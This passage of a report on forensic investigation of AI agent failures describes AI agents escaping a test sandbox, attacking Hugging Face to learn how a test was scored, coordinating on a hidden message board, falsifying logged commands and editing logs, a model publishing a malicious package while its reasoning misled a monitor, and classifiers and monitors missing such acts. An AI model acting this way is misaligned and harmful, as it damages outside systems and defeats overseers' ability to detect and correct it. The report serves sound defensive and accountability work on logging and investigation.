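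Anthropic reports no such experiment on the Mythos 5 run. A useful one would be to strengthen the internal signal that the internet was real and see whether the model still published the package. Even a clear effect would not prove that the signal was a belief. Šekrst and Geld note that a state can influence a choice without being a belief, since a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output might respond in the same way.

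The computation required is another obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 100,000-token run would take about 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing need fewer explanations because they average activations over a stretch of text. With 64 tokens per stretch, the same run would need only about 1,600 explanations. Averaging worked well for invented results, which affected whole passages, but it weakened signals concentrated at a few tokens, and the signal for a wrong choice between report.txt and report_v2.txt could easily be one of these.

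What an NLA reveals also depends on the layer it is trained on. In the audit of the model that exploited its grader, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle revealed the general idea behind the model's behavior, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only specific habits.

For now, activations are most useful for suggesting what to test. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, NLA explanations showed a fixation on the user's supposed native language. This led researchers to suspect the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. The Jacobian lens is a newer tool that identifies words a model is ready to use. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* expects it to play a similar role and calls it useful but limited for investigating unusual behavior.

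The lost report could be investigated in the same way. Suppose the agent had written no reasoning before the deletion, and an NLA explanation of the preceding token mentioned an older file without a version number. The investigator could rename report.txt to report_v3.txt in the transcript and resample. If the agent then chose the wrong file in 5% of runs instead of 73%, the original name was probably a cause. The evidence for this would come from the new runs, since the investigator would have used the activation only to choose which edit to test.

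## When the logs are incomplete or false

Recomputation and resampling start from a transcript, so any mistake in the transcript carries over into the results. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators got unusually good access to what the agents had written and done, but they still had to work out how much of the record was missing and how much was true.

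### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. Agents began reaching the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

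OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

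### What the investigators received

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which OpenAI had copied on July 20. Most entries were fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

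For the first two visits, the investigators had at most 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this set left out, they took random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Searching for signs of a known attack tends to miss agents whose part in it was less obvious, so a broad and simple rule is usually a better way to choose evidence.

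The investigators then repeated their test on the full set with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more only to an agent. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. The test doesn't measure coverage of actions that left no message on the board.

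Some of the missing activity disappeared when containers reset. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent runs its commands. A reset returned the container to an earlier state, along with the agent's memory and transcript, so the most recent part of both was lost. One agent found messages on the board in its own name that it couldn't remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what agents did after they found the board. Other transcripts stopped too early. In one case, a script that an agent had set up posted a message three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

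Agents had also falsified some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts.

The two published reports seem to conflict on how serious this was. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from those transcripts, but neither report explains the difference. The false entries were all small, obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler ones and found none, though a successful falsification might be impossible to detect from the transcript alone.

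The investigators also couldn't query the internal model, which did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They therefore couldn't ask it follow-up questions or resample from it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage instead of deleting them, so it could still allow such experiments later.

### Working out when things happened

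The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. If an agent saw time t₁ at step a and time t₂ at step b, the estimate for a step k in between is

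t = t₁ + (k − a) / (b − a) × (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose the agent in the lost report example saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, and deleted the file at step 106. The formula puts the deletion at 14:03, but it assumes that every step takes equally long. If step 103 was a download that took eight minutes, the deletion happened after 14:08. If the user had sent an email at 14:05 telling the agent to stop, an investigator using the estimate would wrongly conclude that the email came too late.

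The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. These results overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easier to estimate from one another. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. For 10 of these, the investigators had used times that agents had seen, which were right to within seconds. The other 10 were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes. These times are accurate enough to describe how the attack developed over several days, but not to determine which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

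### Hugging Face's record

Hugging Face based its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on more than 17,000 recorded events. The company published a fuller timeline on July 27. The interactive version of that timeline, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13.

Some of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. The agents had taken over a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for the attack. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion. It reconstructed the agents' actions from those logs and matched them with its own platform's logs.

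Hugging Face could tell what had reached its servers, but not who had sent it. On July 16, it didn't know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that only OpenAI could provide that information. OpenAI could read the agents' commands and the replies they received, but it needed Hugging Face to confirm what had happened on its servers.

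The two companies made the connection by comparing details. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. A stolen credential alone would have been weak evidence, since several people can find the same leak, and the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. An unrelated attacker would have been much less likely to match on all three details.

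The records also complement each other on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. Hugging Face's evidence fits either explanation. The transcripts are better evidence of motive, despite the general weaknesses of written reasoning, because hundreds of agents discussed the scoring with each other and planned their work around it.

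Comparing two records can also reveal a problem that neither would reveal alone. Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 UTC on July 9, and the earliest activity is mostly in the Modal customer's sandbox. In OpenAI's list of events, agents first ran code there at 08:30, six hours later. Hugging Face may have counted earlier submissions that didn't run any code, or OpenAI's list may be missing some activity.

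A third record turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers found pieces of the agents' scripts in public shortened web links and reassembled more than 80,000 of them. Hugging Face confirmed that they matched material from its own investigation, but it hadn't known about this list of links. This evidence is valuable because neither company controlled it, but a stored script doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

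### Logs that an agent can't change

A developer can protect a log by immediately sending each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. Some of OpenAI's agents realized that they could edit the log files inside their own containers. The investigators received different transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had altered past entries in those. A log on a separate machine also survives a reset, so it would have preserved the activity that the containers lost.

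The separation has to include passwords and keys. On July 19, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool's sensors. If a log server accepts credentials from the same store, an agent that breaks into the store may also be able to reach the log.

The message board had less protection than the transcripts. OpenAI copied it on July 20, but by July 19 the agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They think later changes are unlikely but couldn't rule them out because they had no transcripts from July 19.

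A separate log shows that the agent didn't rewrite an entry later, provided nobody has broken into the log server, but the entry may have been wrong when it arrived. If the harness wrongly reports that it deleted report_v2.txt, the log server will store the mistake. Logging an action where it takes effect therefore helps. For the lost report, that means using the file system's own record of the deletion.

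The log server should also number the entries in order and add the time from its own clock, which it regularly checks against an outside source. Agents then can't affect the times by changing the clock in their container, and a missing number reveals a missing entry. The server records when an entry arrived, which may be later than when the action happened. For stronger evidence, a developer can send a cryptographic hash of the log to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time. This proves that the log existed by then, but not when the events in it took place.

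### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of characters in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from zero.

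| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| list folder | 7 × 0 + 11 = 11 | 11 |
| delete report.txt | 7 × 11 + 17 = 94 | 94 |
| send reply | 7 × 94 + 10 = 668 | 68 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "delete report_v2.txt", which has 20 characters. Its hash should now be 7 × 11 + 20 = 97, but the log still has 94, so an investigator can detect the change. A more careful forger would also replace the later hashes. The third would become 89, the last two digits of 7 × 97 + 10 = 689, and the log would look consistent. The investigator could then detect the forgery only with a copy of the original final hash, 68, kept somewhere the forger couldn't reach. The investigator would also need that copy to detect that someone had cut off the last entry, because the remaining hashes would still be consistent.

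The toy function is easy to cheat because any other 17-character entry gives the same result as "delete report.txt". Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes and is designed to make it practically impossible to find a second text with the same hash.

A hash chain shows that nobody has altered the log since the final hash was stored elsewhere, but not that the entries are true. If the harness had recorded "delete report_v2.txt" from the start, although the agent had deleted report.txt, the hashes would be 11, 97 and 89, and every check would succeed. The chain also can't reveal an action that the harness never logged.

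In the OpenAI case, regular hashes of the message board, stored outside the company's research systems, would have removed the doubt about changes on July 19. They wouldn't have helped with the falsified commands, because a hash chain would have preserved the false versions.

Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever held the key, but nothing tied the key to a particular agent. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Developers who sign their logs need to register each agent's key before the run and check the signatures.

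### Records from the other side

Of these remedies, only a counterpart record can expose an entry that was false when it was written. A counterpart record is one that another party to the same event keeps independently. If an agent's transcript shows a harmless request to Hugging Face and Hugging Face's server log shows a harmful one at the same moment, at least one of the records is wrong. To avoid such a mismatch, a forger would have to falsify both records in the same way.

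Agreement between records is weaker evidence when they share a source. Hugging Face's timeline relies partly on logs that the agents produced in the Modal customer's sandbox. A false entry in those logs could have ended up in the timeline, unless it also had to match something in Hugging Face's platform logs. Counterpart records also cover only actions that cross from one party's systems to another's. No outside company had a copy of the plans the agents discussed on the message board.

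The comparison is easier if the harness attaches a unique number to every outgoing request and the receiving service logs it. Otherwise, investigators have to match records by time and content, which is difficult when hundreds of agents are doing similar things and the times are estimates. The other party also has to keep its logs, and investigators need either its consent or a legal right to see them.

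### The cost of reading the record

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million, the total would be 3.9 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost 100 years of full-time work to read them all. OpenAI eventually allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute with its models, enough to go through that total once in about ten minutes.

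The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing for free. It was worth about $400,000, or around $300 per transcript, and few outside investigators could afford that on their own. Wijk and colleagues say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, but they describe their AI analysts as "often-unreliable".

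One analyst missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

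Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst added another risk, because it had taken part in the attack and was one of the models under investigation. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have noticed any. They had few practical alternatives, and checking the results by hand was hard because the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators ran twelve searches of the whole dataset, each for a different kind of behavior, and didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of them.

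Some of the published numbers depend heavily on how the analysts applied a definition. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. The 7% figure for falsified commands comes from 96 transcripts that a search identified, and the investigators know it missed some cases. If the search found 80% of the real cases, for example, there would be about 120, or 9%. Investigators can estimate this detection rate by checking whether a search finds cases they already know about, and by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Having each analyst cite the exact entry behind every claim also helps, as does repeating important searches with a model from another developer.

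Hugging Face had a better experience with AI analysis. Its agents worked through the attack log in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It could check their results against its own platform logs, and it mostly asked what the attacker had done, which is easier to verify than why. It doesn't report how often the agents were wrong, so the two investigations are hard to compare.

Both teams had trouble getting models to read the evidence. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave them access without the cybersecurity filters. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model for this purpose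 before an incident. A company that runs agents could test a model by giving it an old transcript with a few known errors and seeing how many it finds.

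## When to capture a failure that triggers no crash

Linux can save a useful core dump because a fatal signal marks the failure while the program's memory is still in place. A harmful but fluent output produces no such signal. When the agent deleted report.txt, for example, every part of the system reported success. Recognizing the failure requires knowing something about what the user wanted, and that information may arrive long after the server has discarded most of the model's state.

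### Substitutes for a fatal signal

Tool errors are the nearest equivalent to a crash, because the harness receives them immediately and can react without any judgment. But agents often run into errors during normal work, and the lost report involved none. An agent's unusual reaction to an error may be a better trigger. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside companies' systems during a security test. The model had tried to abort the task when it found its target unreachable, and Anthropic reports that it tried to abort seven more times later in the run. A harness that saved a full record whenever an agent tried to abort would have captured this run while it was still in progress.

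A monitor can look for subtler signs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, added after the July disclosures, that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good time to capture evidence, because the action hasn't yet changed any files or outside systems. A much simpler rule, having the harness copy every file before deleting it, would be enough for the lost report.

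Monitors also miss failures. Anthropic's transcript monitor would probably have missed the most serious case, because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled it into flagging only about 19 of the 1,881 actions. A recorder that saved the run at the first flag would still have captured it. But if ordinary actions set off the monitor at the same rate, that recorder would save almost every run of this length.

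Other classifiers gave very different results on the same incidents. The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. Classifiers designed to stop cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic turns these cyberattack classifiers off for security tests because they flag so much.

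User complaints depend on someone noticing the harm and knowing whom to tell. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but Anthropic identified the incident only when it searched its own transcripts in July. The model had registered with a disposable email address, which probably gave PyPI little to trace.

Human reviewers can understand context that a simple rule would miss, but they can read only a small sample. The four incidents that Anthropic has disclosed consisted of seven runs. If reviewers had read a random 1% of all runs, the chance that they would have seen at least one of the seven is

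1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 7%

Reviewers can also ignore a correct alarm. Anthropic found that some had dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

Continuous recording avoids the need to recognize a failure as it happens. Someone only has to notice before the recorder deletes the evidence.

### Recorders that overwrite old data

Aircraft and cars have recorders that write continuously to a limited memory, overwriting the oldest data once that memory is full. An accident or another event stops the overwriting. US requirements for how much history a recorder must keep vary widely.

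| Recorder | Required history | Sampling rate | What preserves the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice recorder | 2 hours, rising to 25 | Continuous audio | Loss of power, or the crew switching it off |
| Flight data recorder | 25 hours of operation | From 8 times a second to once every 64 seconds | Loss of power, or the airline removing it |
| Car event data recorder | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | 2 times a second, rising to 10 | A sudden change in speed, or an airbag |

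The rule for cockpit voice recorders changed because they kept erasing evidence of incidents that didn't end in a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes an Air Canada flight that nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco in July 2017. The plane descended to 100 feet and passed over two other aircraft before climbing away. It then landed safely, and the recorder overwrote the audio before the airline's officials learned how serious the event had been. Investigators lost their best evidence of what the pilots had noticed and said to each other. Investigators have counted at least 14 more investigations since 2018 that suffered from overwritten recordings.

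Cockpit voice recorders have a problem very close to that of AI agents. In a crash, power loss reliably stops the recorder and preserves the recording, but after a near miss, a person has to recognize what happened and switch off the recorder before the recording is overwritten. The FAA gave people more time to do this by requiring 25-hour recorders, at an extra cost of at most about $5,200 each. The requirement already covers new airliners, and existing ones have until May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

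Flight data recorders save space by recording some measurements more often than others. *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal rules), requires aircraft built after August 2002 to record 88 parameters. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012) requires eight readings a second for vertical acceleration, one a second for airspeed, and one every 64 seconds for the crew-selected barometric setting. A record of an AI agent could likewise include the model version once per run and the token scores at every step.

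Car recorders have a more automatic trigger. They hold the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and copy them to permanent memory when a crash changes the car's speed sharply or sets off an airbag. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, raises the required pre-crash data from 5 seconds to 20. The agency's research found that 5 seconds often missed the critical maneuver in crashes at intersections or off the road. The rule also raises the sampling rate, and together the two changes increase the number of readings for each measurement from about 10 to about 200. Manufacturers must start with a quarter of their vehicles in September 2028, and most must cover all of them by September 2031.

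A numerical threshold can miss a real event. Car recorders compare changes in forward speed and sideways speed with the threshold separately, and the threshold is 8 km/h. A crash that changes each by 7 km/h doesn't trigger a recording, although the combined change is

√(7² + 7²) ≈ 9.9 km/h

Separate alarms for an AI agent could miss a combination of events that deserves attention. For example, a slightly suspicious command and a slightly unusual network request might each fall below the threshold for its own alarm.

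The idea of giving AI systems such a recorder dates back at least to Winfield and Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argued that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record what they sense and their relevant internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield says the proposal covers "all robots (and AIs)".

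*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open what data to record, how often, for how long, and how to protect privacy. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues answered some of these questions with a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Their recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behavior. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. In one example, the recorder holds 400 records covering two months.

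The one-way design suits AI agents because an agent that can't write to its recorder directly has fewer ways to tamper with it. The "reason" field is harder to adapt to them. A robot that follows explicit rules can record which rule it applied, but a language model would have to supply its written reasoning, which can be misleading, as Mythos 5 showed.

### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic began searching in July 2026 because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missed set included the January run by the early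 version of Opus 4.6, which had happened about seven months earlier.

The first scan failed because its transcripts did not include the relevant run, so a better monitor would not have helped. OpenAI's investigators had a similar problem when their first set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs from agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. It selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, although the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* credits the scan with discovering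 them.

The result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, because even a model that treats its environment as a simulation needs an address to reach a real system. It is less informative about other failures. If an agent had deleted the wrong report on a local disk, the first stage would probably have excluded the transcript before Claude could review it.

A single monitor would struggle with cases this rare. Seven runs out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000 would have produced about 48,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read, although a computer could easily store them all.

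### How long providers keep the evidence

Anthropic was able to search for the January run because it still had the transcript. It had run the test itself, so a customer's deletion terms presumably didn't apply. A failure in a customer's product might have left much less evidence.

OpenAI's standard terms for developers in 2025 let it keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Some customers could arrange zero retention, under which OpenAI normally stored neither after returning the response. Providers change these terms often and vary them by product, so companies that use agents need to check their current contract.

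With a 30-day limit, a transcript from January would have been deleted by early March, about five months before Anthropic found the incident. With zero retention, even a complaint ten minutes after the failure would come too late. The provider could save anything only if a trigger fired during the run and the contract allowed the provider to act on it.

However, the customer can keep its own record. Ezell and colleagues recommend that both developers and the companies that deploy agents retain activity logs for investigators. The customer's record may lack the readable chain of thought and any instructions the provider added. But a company that uses Codex could store the encrypted chain of thought, and OpenAI could decrypt it for an investigation if it still had the key.

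### A year of tokens or an hour of activations

Suppose a service handles one million agent runs a day, each 100,000 tokens long, on a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B. As calculated earlier, the token numbers for one run take 0.4 MB and the activation vectors take 131 GB.

Tokens for a year: 1,000,000 × 365 × 0.4 MB = 146 TB

Activations for an hour: 1,000,000 / 24 × 131 GB ≈ 5,460 TB

An hour of activations takes about 37 times as much space as a year of tokens, so the space for a year of tokens would hold only 96 seconds of activations. This ratio is the same for a service of any size, because both figures grow in proportion to the number of runs. To save the activations, the provider would also have to write about 1.5 TB every second. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has smaller activation vectors, the ratio would still be about 12.

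The token estimate assumes that the software saves only what changed between requests. If it saved all 500 requests of each run in full, a year of tokens could take up to 73,000 TB, far more than the hour of activations.

A one-hour buffer is also too short for long runs. Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work each. Mythos 5 settled on its plan around action 67 and published the package around action 1,400. If the actions were evenly spaced, between 7 and 24 hours passed between the two. A one-hour buffer that froze when the package appeared would contain the publication but not the decision. The recorder should keep data for the whole run and start counting down to deletion when the run ends.

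These figures favor keeping a small record of every run for a long time, and a larger record only briefly unless something suspicious happens.

| Tier | Contents | Kept for | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic record of every run | Tokens, settings, seed, versions, times of actions, and activation fingerprints | One year | 438 TB |
| Temporary record of every run | One layer's vector at each tool call, and the top 20 scores for every token | Seven days after the run ends | 140 TB |
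| Frozen record of suspicious runs | Everything above, plus affected files, the state of tools, and server logs | Until an investigation ends | 8 TB a year, plus the files and logs |

The basic record takes 1.2 MB per run and the temporary one 20 MB. The last row assumes that triggers freeze one run in 1,000. The three tiers together need about 586 TB, roughly a ninth of the space for one hour of full activations. The provider should also keep the weights and serving software for every version for as long as it keeps any basic records from that version.

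Triggers for freezing a record can be much more sensitive than triggers for stopping an agent, because a false alarm uses about 21 MB of storage instead of interrupting someone's work. The 48,000 false alarms in the earlier example would take only about 1 TB, not counting copied files. Reasonable triggers include any monitor alert, an attempt to abort, a user complaint, and a connection to the internet from an environment that should have none. The last trigger would probably have caught all four of Anthropic's incidents, regardless of what the models wrote about simulations.

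Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage. Pilots' associations objected to longer cockpit recordings, and FlightGlobal reports that the FAA considered the safety benefit more important. But a cockpit recorder covers a few people at work, whereas a year of tokens would include whatever millions of users typed or showed to an agent. A provider could reduce the risk by encrypting the basic records and requiring two people to approve access, but it would still hold the data. Customers with zero retention would have to store the basic record themselves.

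### A failure noticed in minutes and one noticed after seven months

Suppose that ten minutes after the deletion, the user notices report.txt is missing and presses a button to report a problem. The button sends the run's ID, and the provider freezes the record. The provider can see from the saved scores how close the choice was, then rerun the model and check the result against the saved data. Because the harness copied the file before deleting it, the user also gets the file back. Without that copy, the frozen record would show the folder with the file already missing.

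The policy works less well if the complaint doesn't identify the run. A support team might take a week to work out which of a customer's thousands of runs deleted the file, and by then the temporary record could be gone. The harness should therefore log the run's number with every action, so that a search for the file name leads to the right transcript.

In Anthropic's January incident, the records available to investigators would have depended on whether a trigger fired at the time. An alert about unexpected internet access, or the model's first attempt to abort, would have preserved everything. Without a trigger, the temporary record would have expired by mid-February, but the basic record would still have existed in August. Investigators could have used it to read the transcript, recompute the activations, and resample the model from different points. They would have needed the temporary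 record mainly if something missing from the basic record had affected the model. Logs at the affected companies might also have expired.

Recomputation would have required the weights of an early version that Anthropic never released. Anthropic evidently still had those weights during its investigation, because it asked that version follow-up questions, but its public promise to preserve weights might not have covered them.

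A limit of one year is still somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic found the January run after seven months because another company's disclosure prompted a search in July. If that disclosure had come the following spring, the basic record might already have expired. Keeping it for a second year would take another 438 TB, less than five minutes of full activations would take.

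## What the law requires, limits and lets investigators see

The law constrains how long providers keep their records. Some laws set a minimum period, privacy law gives them reason to delete records sooner, and a court can order a company to keep data it was about to delete. Other rules determine who may read the records that are kept. Most of these rules wouldn't help the user who lost a report, because legislators wrote them for larger harms or for particular uses of AI.

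### What companies must keep

The explicit logging rules in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organizations that use the systems in their work. These articles would not normally apply to an assistant that tidies folders.

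Article 12 lists specific contents only for the logs of systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. Logs for other high-risk systems need only record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. A company could argue that a list of tool calls is enough, even if it leaves out the context for those calls. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Anthropic's January break-in came to light about seven months later, and a company that kept only the minimum would have deleted the log by then.

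Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists deadlines of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other cases. The requirement doesn't cover near misses. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, if a faulty system prompt had caused the harm, the provider couldn't test a rewritten prompt in the live system before telling them. Resampling from a copy should be allowed, since it doesn't change the original. The restriction doesn't cover automatic deletion of data, such as a transcript with a 30-day retention limit.

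These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets later dates for the high-risk rules: December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, no company has to keep Article 12 logs yet. The package doesn't postpone Article 73, but Article 73 has little to apply to until the definition of a high-risk system takes effect.

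The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. Developers of the most capable ones must track and report serious incidents, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details, and developers can sign it as a way to show that they comply. Signatories document the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind those outputs, and any safeguards that failed. They keep this documentation for at least five years. That requirement covers only what a developer gathers about a known incident, so the developer may still delete ordinary transcripts before anyone notices that one of them is relevant to an incident.

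### Reports without evidence

Three US states now require developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained ones, to report certain incidents: California under SB 53, New York under the RAISE Act and Illinois under SB 315. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. The text of SB 53 supports this. It requires a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, all of which a developer could provide after deleting the transcript.

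Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, but this doesn't fully fill the gap because an auditor can examine only records that still exist. If a developer kept transcripts for 30 days, an auditor who came once a year could read about a twelfth of that year's transcripts.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reports. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but hurt nobody, and California officials said it didn't meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance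 think tank GovAI.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition and shortens the usual deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. In both states, the deadline starts running only when the developer learns of the incident, so shortening it doesn't speed up detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before any such deadline would have started.

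### Federal guidance

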